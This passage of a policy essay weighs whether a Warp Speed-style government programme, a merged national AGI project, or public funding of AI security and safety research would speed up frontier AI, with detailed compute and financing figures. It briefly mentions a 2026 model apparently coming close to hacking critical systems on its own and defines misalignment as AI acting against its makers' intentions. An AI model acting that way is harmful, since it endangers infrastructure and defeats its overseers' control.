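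They were also very unsure, with the average participant's 90% range running from 11% to 61%. The organisers showed them 35 past American innovations, sorted into overlapping groups. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of the advances in AI. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates after seeing these figures. Even so, they finished far below the 59% that the organisers' statistical tool produced when it gave every group equal weight. Most of the gap probably comes from their views of current politics and of how far ahead the companies are.

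The workshop is much less useful for comparing speed, because it asked who would build AIR-10, not which route would get there first. A state project could be the fastest route and still be unlikely because politicians dislike the idea. Laye's programme wouldn't count as government-led, since the companies would still decide when to train their models, so it falls in the same 66% as scenarios in which the government does nothing.

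Some of the participants' reasons support his case, though. Four said government laboratories were too far behind to catch up in time, and four said AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan. Both are reasons to work through the companies if speed is the aim.

### Other versions of the idea

The Special Competitive Studies Project invoked Warp Speed before Laye did. Its January 2025 *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* called for several government-funded AGI "moonshots" at once. One was a large AI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge, as at Warp Speed. The think tank expected military engineers and quick permits to speed up construction. The plan gives the state a much bigger role than Laye does, and it copies Warp Speed's chain of command more than its contracts. The think tank also proposed loans, loan guarantees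 and share purchases to draw private money into AI infrastructure.

Benson Pham, a 2026 politics graduate, stays closer to Warp Speed's division of labour, although he draws on older examples. His *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, in the Hamiltonian Journal, proposes a National AGI Consortium with a private-sector majority on its board. The companies would keep ownership and match the government's money. The government would clear permits for power and grid connections, take on infrastructure risk that private lenders won't, and guarantee demand by promising to buy. Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years.

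Pham's closest model is SEMATECH, a group of fourteen American chip companies that split a $200 million annual budget evenly with the Defense Department from the late 1980s. The companies set the research agenda, and Pham credits the group with restoring the industry's lead over Japan. In 1994 its board voted to stop taking federal money after 1996. He uses this example to answer critics who expect such programmes to waste money, play favourites or never end.

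However, SEMATECH was tiny compared with frontier AI. Pham cites OpenAI's plan to spend $115 billion between 2024 and 2029, or about $19 billion a year, which is nearly a hundred times SEMATECH's budget before adjusting for inflation. A consortium that matched companies' spending at this scale would attract far more lobbying and be harder to close.

Others also object to state ownership but don't propose a Warp Speed programme. Vikram Khanna, in The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*, argues that governments are rarely the fastest builders of new technology, because bureaucracies reward caution while breakthroughs need trial and error. He would prefer the state to act as a referee. Lawfare has published a case for a broad national effort like the Apollo programme, on the grounds that the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model.

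Sam Altman's view is less clear. He said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't think this likely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. SoylentNews, an aggregator drawing on Fortune, reports that he also called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important".

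### Does frontier AI suit this kind of programme?

D'Souza and colleagues warn that most problems don't suit a programme like Warp Speed, and give five tests for finding the ones that do. They apply the tests to subjects such as Alzheimer's disease and carbon removal, but not to AI.

**National importance.** The problem has to be very large, and the government has to treat it as a top priority. Frontier AI meets both conditions. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI strategy, and its vice chair, Scott Kupor, says the aim is to keep winning "responsibly", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The pandemic was costing $26 billion a day, but advocates have no equivalent estimate of what a year's delay in AI would cost the country, so it is difficult to say how much a year's head start is worth.

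**Time sensitivity.** Delay should cause losses that mount week by week, and there is often a deadline after which the innovation loses much of its value. An atomic bomb was worth far less if Germany got one first. The advocates' deadline is the day China reaches AGI, and Pham says Chinese models are only months behind. If the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting military or economic lead, AI passes this test easily. But if the second country gets most of the same benefits a few months later, the deadline matters much less. Nobody knows which is true, so it is unclear whether AI passes.

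**The job should need unusual cooperation** between agencies and companies, under one command. The advocates' case is stronger on this point. Pham reports waits of up to seven years to connect data centres to the grid in some places, and no AI company can fix that alone. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants faced an imaginary race against a $200 billion Chinese AGI programme and stressed the need for a framework for government and AI companies to work together. The Super Intelligence Force is a possible start, but it is still drawing up recommendations, whereas Slaoui and Perna could act without asking permission.

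Two workshop participants doubted that rival companies could work together effectively on research, and Warp Speed never asked Pfizer and Moderna to develop a vaccine jointly.

**The technological goal must be well defined.** Buyers must be able to specify what they want, and the science must be fairly mature. D'Souza and colleagues measure maturity on the nine-point scale used by NASA and the Defense Department, which runs from basic research at 1 to working use at 9. Messenger RNA vaccines were at about 6 or 7 before the pandemic. Crash programmes are good at applying existing science but bad at producing new science. During the Second World War, one delivered a flu vaccine in under two years because scientists had been doing the groundwork since the 1930s, while similar efforts against anthrax failed.

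AIR-10 is a better target than AGI, because someone has at least described a test for it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney accept that nobody may ever run that test, in which case a panel of experts would have to judge. The larger difficulty is whether the technology is mature enough. If today's methods will reach AIR-10 with more computing power and engineering, frontier AI is about as mature as messenger RNA was before Warp Speed. But Laye thinks half the answer lies in new kinds of research. If he's right, his target is too low on the maturity scale for the programme he recommends.

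**An inadequate commercial market.** Frontier AI capabilities do not meet this condition. D'Souza and colleagues defend the Cancer Moonshot's modest budget, $1.8 billion over seven years, partly because whoever cures cancer will be richly rewarded anyway. The same is true of whoever builds the best AI model.

They do acknowledge that a market can deliver a product too slowly. A drug company may get about the same price for a vaccine this year or in five years, so it has little reason to pay extra for speed. AI companies are under more pressure to move quickly, because customers can switch to a rival that releases its model first.

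Markets work less well when most of the benefit of an investment goes to people other than the investor. One estimate put the worldwide value of an early Covid vaccine course at $5,800, while the United States paid at most $40. Pham sees a similar gap in standards for testing models and in research on how they work inside, because no company has enough reason to pay for work that helps them all. Protection from foreign spies fits this pattern best among the items on Laye's list, since a stolen model could harm the whole country and the company that lost it would bear only part of that harm.

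## The case that state ownership or a central project would be faster

Laye would leave the AI companies as rivals, each with its own chips, staff and secrets. Others want a single national project, partly because they think it would reach AGI sooner. The best known of them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who published *IV. The Project* in June 2024 as part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

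Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to "voluntarily" merge, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought it was the only sane option.

He expected the government to deal with the merged companies much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture, and did not insist on state ownership. Even so, his plan differs greatly from Warp Speed, which left the vaccine makers separate. His argument depends much more on merging the AI companies than on who owns the result.

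Most of his reasons concern security and control. He doubted that start-ups could keep their work from Chinese spies, and he did not want a chief executive in sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. But the essay also contains parts of an argument about speed, and a fuller version goes like this:

1. One project could use all the chips that the companies now divide among themselves.
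2. Its researchers could use every company's unpublished methods.
3. The government could put a single project first in line for power and hardware.
4. The government could guard the work well enough to stop China copying it.
5. Nobody would spend time and money repeating what a rival had already done.

### What one pool of chips would gain

Only the first step has a numerical estimate, which comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated the largest model that a national project could train by the end of 2027, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP).

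They assumed that the government would start the project, that the companies' chips would go into one pool, and that spending would reach the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme at its peak. That share is 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar it costs. Three years of spending then buys a training run of:

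0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The first 0.8 excludes non-hardware costs. The bracket covers the three years, with computing per dollar rising 30% a year. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips at 40% of capacity. The final 2 reflects a faster number format.

Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's American sales forward, which gave them the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results. It is about 500 times the largest run known at the time and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4 in 2023. They thought a national project would reach that scale about two years early.

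Such a cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the power was available, because utilities already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants for 2027 and the Defense Production Act could give the project's orders priority.

Pooling the chips would account for about one of the two years. It would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, and the largest training runs have been growing by about that much every year. This gain would come only once, because after the merger the project would have to wait for new chips like everyone else.

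The second year would have to come from extra money and priority. The money now looks less impressive because companies were already expecting to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than the Apollo share. The end-2027 date also looks less likely, since no project began and the companies would now have to hand over their chips within months.

Another problem is that the largest known run has hardly grown. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still considered xAI's Grok 4 the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly above the run Berg and Ho started from a year earlier. The figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is 400 times as large. If the largest run grew at Epoch AI's long-run rate of five times a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the companies would reach that figure in spring 2029. A national project that met the end-2027 date would then save a little over a year.

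Companies often keep the size of their runs secret, so there may well be larger ones. But if they have the chips for one giant run and are choosing not to do it, giving them more chips would help less than the estimate suggests. Berg and Ho themselves note that researchers need smaller trial runs before a very large one, and that these take time however many chips there are. They add that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more effort than expected.

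Dean Ball raised a different doubt in November 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*. He noted that OpenAI's o1 model used more computing when answering questions, and asked whether $100 billion training clusters would be necessary. The companies have since committed far more than that to computing, so they evidently think they need the chips. But a merger would help most if they needed all the chips in one place for one model, and that is less clear.

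### Secrets, priority and theft

AI researchers used to publish their important methods, but by 2024, according to Aschenbrenner, the companies were keeping them secret. A merger would help if the companies know different things. Suppose one company's method doubles what it gets from its chips, and another's increases it by half. If the two methods work together, the merged project gets three times as much from the same chips, which equals about eight months of growth at a five-fold annual rate.

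Those numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies can supply real ones. If the companies have found the same tricks independently, or staff have carried them from one company to another, the gain is close to zero. A merged project would also have to choose between the companies' technical approaches, and Ball asked who would make that decision.

State priority is a weaker reason for merging than it first appears, because Warp Speed gave priority ratings to private companies without merging them. Merging would still help somewhat, because a rating only gives an advantage over customers who don't have one. If the government gave five AI companies the same rating, they would still compete with each other for Nvidia's chips, while a single project would have no such rivals. But the benefit is that more chips end up in one place, which was already counted in the first step.

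Protection from theft was the reason Aschenbrenner stressed most. He thought China could steal the algorithms and the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that a private company probably couldn't stop a determined state. In his view, only the government could provide the vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres. These measures wouldn't speed up American AI and would probably slow it down, since researchers would be working in secure rooms with what he called "reduced freedom to leave". They help only if the aim is to stay ahead of China, because a stolen model wipes out the lead.

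Some of the copying since then did not require a break-in. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction usually means asking a model many questions and training another model on its answers. Guarding the weights does not prevent this if the company sells access to the model. A secret state project would prevent it by having no customers, but it would also lose the revenue that helps pay for chips.

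The last step, avoiding duplicated work, also overlaps with the first, because most of what companies waste when they train similar models is computing. The rest is researchers' time, and no one has measured it. Some duplication is a useful hedge, as it was with the vaccines. A merged project that chose the wrong approach would have no American rival to overtake it. It could try several approaches at once, but that would divide up its chips again.

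Advocates also have to subtract the time a merger takes from the time it saves. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to start a couple of years early so that it could tighten security, brief officials and "build a functioning merged lab". Epoch AI estimates that pooling the chips would save about one year, so a merger that disrupted research for even half of his preparation time would cancel that gain. He also expected the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as it was in 1939 and 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his atomic research.

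Aschenbrenner's forecast still has until 2028 to come true, but the early signs are mixed at best. He thought a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, would push Washington to start a central project. Anthropic's Mythos model came fairly close to that in 2026. Washington's response has included an executive order and a task force, but no merger. The companies have also become much harder to combine. Aschenbrenner called them start-ups in 2024, but Anthropic now has public shareholders and is worth about $2 trillion.

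### Who would run the project, and who would pay

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy, spent a year studying how a national project might operate. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies which part of the government should own the project. They settled on the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure and nuclear secrets.

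However, most of the energy, defence and security specialists the Harrises spoke to, including some inside the government, did not think the government would run the project well day to day. Frontier AI moves too fast and requires quick, confident decisions about people and money. The Harrises therefore proposed limiting the government to high-level supervision and monitoring of security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. They concluded that the project would realistically have to be a public-private partnership.

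These opinions came from interviews, and nobody has tested them on a frontier AI project. But the Harrises wanted the government much more involved in AI, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate its weaknesses.

The Harrises' funding plan also relies on the companies. The $300 billion that the big cloud companies expected to spend in 2025 was almost 20% of what Congress controls through its annual budget, and the project would cost significantly more. The Harrises would keep private investors paying by giving them a share of the profits from any model that the project could safely sell, and possibly tax breaks. One way to divide the revenue would be by each company's market value at the time of the merger, but they warned that this could give the largest companies too much influence over their regulators.

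The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Harris and Harris thought private incentives had already "done a great job so far" at improving capabilities. This division of labour is close to Laye's, except that the government's money would go to a single project.

Congress could in principle pay for everything. The Harrises thought it would do so only after an alarming demonstration of what AI could do, by which time it would probably be too late to set the project up securely.

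### What the China commission asked for

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, gave the idea its most official backing. In the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. Readers could easily take the recommendation as a call for a state-run project.

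The detail is much closer to Warp Speed. The Commission asked for two specific things:

- authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others", with money to match;
- a "DX rating" for items in the AI supply chain, which is the Pentagon's highest priority rating.

Multiyear contracts matter because a company building a data centre wants a commitment that lasts longer than one year's budget. Neither request would transfer ownership, and the recommendation does not mention merging the companies. The word "acquiring" could mean buying AGI from a contractor.

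A DX rating would still give the government a great deal of power. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that it would give the government priority for every chip Nvidia sells, as well as for AI models, data services and electrical transformers. It would not let the government seize private property, but he thought it came close to command over whatever resources the project needed. He also objected that the Commission never justified the proposal. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report of nearly 800 pages, and he suspected that someone had inserted the recommendation to test the public's reaction.

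The Commission's next set of proposals supports the narrower reading. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) recommends a military drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would operate, so the commissioners were explicit when they wanted state ownership. They also proposed an industrial finance body that could buy shares and guarantee purchases, and a national goal to lead in quantum computing by 2030. The public recommendations on technology do not repeat the call for an AGI programme, though one on advanced technology competition with China is classified.

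The 2024 recommendation mostly shows that people use the phrase "Manhattan Project" loosely, so it is poor evidence that Washington's China experts think state ownership would be faster.

### People who want state ownership for other reasons

Some of the clearest calls for state ownership have little to do with speed. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning both companies into government agencies if they fail financially. Research would move to something like the national laboratories, and the computing would be run like a public utility. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, and Nathan Sanders want AI that is accountable to the public, carries no advertising and is trained only on properly licensed data.

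They use the argument about duplicated work to reach the opposite conclusion. They want to merge research efforts to cut cost and environmental damage, and they would spend less on training. They call AGI a "fanciful and anti-social goal". A government that followed their advice would probably reach AGI later, and they would be content with that.

Their condition has not been met either. They wrote in August 2026, when technology shares were falling. Anthropic's successful listing that November makes a state rescue look unlikely for now, though it does not prove that the company will ever be reliably profitable.

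In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal propose that the government build its own data centres, train its own models and hire its own experts. Private companies would continue to operate, but would be regulated rather like utilities. Sitaraman and Pascal are mainly concerned with independence, since a government that relies on a few powerful companies for its AI may have to accept their terms. They also argue that public AI would encourage innovation, which has some bearing on speed. But their plan would add a competitor to the existing companies and divide computing power further.

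In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), Glenn Lockwood replied that the government could not find the staff. Lockwood had moved from government supercomputing into the AI infrastructure business, and he said he was an expert in neither AI nor policy. Sitaraman and Pascal hoped for a "more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood thought no such people existed in AI. He argued that the government would lose experts to industry until it could offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supported its best people, and he thought a bigger budget alone would not fix that.

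His objection applies even more strongly to Schneier and Sanders's proposal, which would bring salaries into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied staff leave. It applies less to Aschenbrenner's merger, in which researchers could stay on private contracts at their current pay. Some would still object to constant monitoring, and Ball pointed out that many of the companies' researchers are not American citizens. A project that excluded them would lose people its rivals abroad would gladly hire.

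Lockwood also argued that the public sector cannot build its own version of what the AI industry has built. The government's supercomputing programmes rely heavily on private firms. The contractor UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and companies such as IBM and HPE built the machines. He thought bringing this work in-house would only add costs and paperwork, and he said he would "love to hear the long-form version" of the argument that government involvement would speed up AI.

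Oak Ridge is an awkward example for Lockwood, though, because the federal government owns the laboratory. It has had leading supercomputers for years while a contractor managed the staff. Lockwood has a good case against the government employing the researchers itself, but a much weaker one against the government owning the data centres and hiring a company to run them.

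## The case that government money would add little speed

Laye wants the state to help the AI companies, and Aschenbrenner expected the state to merge them. Both assume that companies left alone would develop AI more slowly than they could. Sceptics reply that Operation Warp Speed mostly solved a money problem, which frontier AI doesn't have.

Vaccine makers in 2020 couldn't be sure of buyers, because the pandemic might end before their vaccines were ready. The government's orders removed that worry and much of the cost of failure.

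AI companies already have customers. Anthropic's run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. The $81 billion figure comes from the company's own filing.

OpenAI's run rate is less certain. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts it at $50 billion, relying on unnamed sources. News outlets had reported $70 billion in September. That figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own. When a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. With either figure, these companies don't need a government order to know that buyers exist, though an order might influence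 what they build.

AI companies also build capacity before they know they will need it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it uses it. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) adds up seven of the company's computing contracts and gets $630 billion, of which Anthropic must pay about 70%, or about $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. That commitment is more than twenty times Warp Speed's budget, and it closely resembles at-risk manufacturing with private money.

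The AI industry also spreads its risk, without the government having to arrange it. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and its rivals train competing models at the same time.

### How small $18 billion now looks

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks planned spending on buildings and equipment at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all build data centres. In January the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October the forecast was $720–740 billion. Warp Speed's $18 billion is about 2.5% of that. The companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September, which is roughly the vaccine programme's budget every eight days. The $29.8 billion that the government had committed by September 2021 would be about 4% of their forecast spending for the year.

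This comparison is a little unfair because not all of the money goes into frontier models. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and much of the new computing capacity will serve ordinary cloud customers.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $18 billion would cover such computing at Anthropic alone for about eighteen months. That sum would have been enormous for the company in early 2025, when it took in less than $1.2 billion in six months. But by the time it filed to go public, it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the listing and a private share sale would bring in about $104.8 billion more after fees.

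### Private companies are carrying the risk

Anthropic was much smaller in November 2025, with annualized revenue under $9 billion, when it announced that it would spend $50 billion on American computing infrastructure. A Warp Speed programme might have helped a company like this, whose planned spending far exceeded its income.

Lenders put up nearly $50 billion anyway, much of it arranged before Anthropic's sales took off, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). About $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Investors committed the other $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy chips designed by Google and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt.

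Broadcom, which profits when these chips sell, agreed to cover lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Google made similar promises about the rent on the data centres. Similarly, the US government agreed to pay vaccine makers such as Novavax even if their vaccines failed. Broadcom's maximum loss on this one deal is larger than the figure usually given for Warp Speed's whole budget.

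The interest rates give a rough idea of what a federal guarantee would have added. Investors accepted 5.75% on the main part of the debt that Broadcom backed and wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it didn't back. If a government guarantee had lowered the rate on that $4.5 billion to 5.75%, Anthropic would have saved about $124 million a year, or roughly half a day's sales at its October run rate.

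Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit frontier computing in the near term. One company's success doesn't prove this for the others, but Broadcom and its partners have described the deal as the start of a much larger plan that would also serve OpenAI.

### What more cash cannot buy quickly

The companies are short of chips and electricity rather than money. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

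Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A grant would not have helped Microsoft build faster that quarter, because it was already struggling to spend the money it had.

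Chip factories take years to build. Nvidia, Google and AMD design their own AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory on 15 May 2020, the same day the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, and the factory did not reach volume production until late 2024. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of the fast memory that AI chips need, and their new plants also take time to build.

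When supply can't grow, extra money mostly raises the price. Suppose chipmakers can deliver a million chips next year and AI companies have $40 billion to spend on them, or $40,000 a chip. If the government adds $10 billion, the price could rise to $50,000, but there would still be a million chips. In practice, suppliers also ration chips instead of raising prices all the way, but rationing doesn't produce more chips either.

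Money can still move chips to the companies that want them most. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia chips run by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business and a direct competitor. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month, spending the equivalent of Warp Speed's budget in six months. Aschenbrenner wanted a merger partly to bring rivals' chips together, but this contract lets one rival rent chips from another without merging.

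Getting power is slow for different reasons. Epoch AI points out that an empty field is no substitute for a data centre site with electricity, which needs a large power connection, completed grid work, permits and equipment. Anthropic got its capacity sooner by using several developers that already had these. Three of them, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, had been mining bitcoin, which also uses a lot of electricity.

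The rules for connecting to the grid are also unsettled. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The government could help a great deal by using its authority over these rules rather than by spending money.

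The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Public money would not have prevented that delay.

The sceptics' argument is much weaker over a longer period. Public money spent on chip factories and power plants in 2027 could add capacity by the early 2030s. That would be useful if AGI is still ten years away, but most people who want a Warp Speed for AI expect AGI much sooner.

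### If private money runs out

Investors could also become less willing to fund AI companies, and OpenAI would probably be affected first. Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* reports that the company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $10 billion. The loss is an adjusted figure that leaves out some costs, and it comes from documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. Press reports in September 2025 said OpenAI expected to burn about $115 billion in cash through 2029. An operating loss is not the same as cash burned, but at the third-quarter rate OpenAI would lose $115 billion in less than three years.

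The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, has raised the first $11 billion, and has put off its stock market listing until 2027. The $11 billion would cover about one quarter's losses.

OpenAI has already raised the idea of government support. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could make its chips cheaper to finance and let it borrow more. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one. Altman said the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major frontier AI companies and that if one failed, others would take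 its place.

Sacks is probably right about a company that fails through its own mistakes. Its researchers could join rivals, who would want its chips. A loss of confidence in the whole industry is a harder case. D'Souza and colleagues found that vaccines using the same technology tended to fail together. AI companies might also fail together, since they all depend on investors believing that AI will be profitable.

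Broadcom and Google would be less reliable guarantors in that case. Suppliers have also become shareholders. Seven technology companies, most of which make chips or sell computing, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its listing, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. They have other businesses, but they would lose sales, the value of their shares and the money they had guaranteed at once.

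The big cloud companies' finances already show signs of strain. Fitzgerald reports that the combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which is the cash left from their business after paying for buildings and equipment, fell to $62 billion over the past year from $209 billion the year before. In the latest quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, reducing its market value by about $500 billion. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an Italian report, Bank of America thinks the big cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and run short of cash by about $163 billion.

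The big cloud companies can borrow to cover a shortfall like that, but only while lenders expect the sales to come. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver. That is well above even Anthropic's October run rate.

Schneier and Sanders' proposal to nationalize the companies starts from the possibility that the companies fail. They give several reasons why the sales might not come. A new model loses its value within months, the best models are similar, and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Business customers are also learning to use less AI for the same work.

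Sales figures so far suggest the opposite. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew three and a half times from the start of the year to August. It describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing, which produces better AI. The loop could also run backwards. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47% in the third quarter, though that is still very fast.

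A standby guarantee, which would pay out only if private lenders withdrew, is less open to the sceptics' objection than a large budget. It would keep construction going through a panic, when money would be scarce but chips and builders would be available. But lenders who expect a rescue take less care over what they finance.

Advocates also reply that private profit can fall short of the public benefit. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites treatments that nobody can patent, checks on whether published studies hold up, and defences against misuse of AI. These are good reasons to pay for particular uses of AI, but the case for subsidizing the most capable general models is weaker. Customers may well get more value from those models than they pay for, but companies also spend heavily to take customers from each other, which can push investment above the level that is best for society. Nobody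 has measured which effect is larger.

### How to tell if money has become the limit

Falling share prices are a poor test of whether AI companies can raise money. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised over $107 billion in November, even though the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October.

If a lack of money were slowing AI development, chips and powered data centres would go unrented while developers cut back training because they couldn't pay. At the moment, customers are waiting for capacity.

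Microsoft cut its budget in October because deliveries were late. A cut made because lenders had refused, or because shareholders had revolted over cash flow, would suggest that money was the constraint. Amazon still expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' total is likely to reach $1 trillion.

Interest rates on debt that no supplier backs would probably change before budgets do. Investors accepted 8.5% on Anthropic's unbacked debt. If they demanded a much higher rate next time, or would lend only with a guarantee, a federal backstop would start to matter for speed.

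Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI offers an early test of the sceptics' case. Either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. A cancellation would weaken their case if Anthropic did not replace the chips and SpaceXAI then struggled to find another tenant. It would prove little if Anthropic had found better chips elsewhere.

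## The case for speeding up safety, security and science instead

If the leading AI companies can pay for better models themselves, the government could spend its money on work they have little reason to do. People who hold this view would use the Warp Speed method for safety research, defences against AI misuse, and science. The most detailed plans are in the Institute for Progress's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection that began in August 2025 and now has ten projects for science and seven for security.

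In its foreword, IFP argues that the order in which new abilities arrive can matter as much as the abilities themselves. The same AI system can find security holes for attackers or for the people who fix them, so it matters who uses it first. IFP cites Warp Speed as a past example of speeding up a defence. It also estimates that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment (AI that acts against its makers' intentions) gets about $100 million a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much about every three days on computing for training, research and internal use. IFP's estimate dates from 2025 and probably leaves out much of what companies spend on their own safety staff, so the true gap is smaller.

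### What the money would buy

The Institute for Progress essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* describes a plan to protect model weights from the most capable foreign governments. The plan could cost more than Warp Speed did. Companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security can fall behind a rival that doesn't. When the essay came out, Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

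The sprint would take two to three years, with the White House coordinating the defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies. They would start with small secure data centres that run finished models, then build full-scale ones for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the buildings and run them with private partners, as it does with the national laboratories. That is more state ownership than Warp Speed involved, though the companies would stay private. Government hackers would attack the systems every quarter. Officials could leave the strictest tools unused until a model was dangerous enough to need them, so the essay claims the programme would not in itself slow AI down.

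A much cheaper plan comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, wants the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to lead a consortium with companies and universities. It would study three problems that he thinks the market neglects:

- abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow;
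- protection of AI hardware and infrastructure from foreign states;
- failures that arise when many AI agents interact.

Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' problems, and the companies would keep the commercial rights. The consortium would use the same flexible contracts that the Pentagon used for vaccines, and could promise to buy products with clear milestones, such as a secure cluster for large training runs. A fellowship for young researchers, including the grants they would hand out, would cost about $40 million a year. Kraprayoon thinks agencies could start without new money by shifting 5–10% of their existing AI research funds. His proposal is closer to ordinary research funding than to a crash programme, and he doesn't set a date for solving any of the problems.

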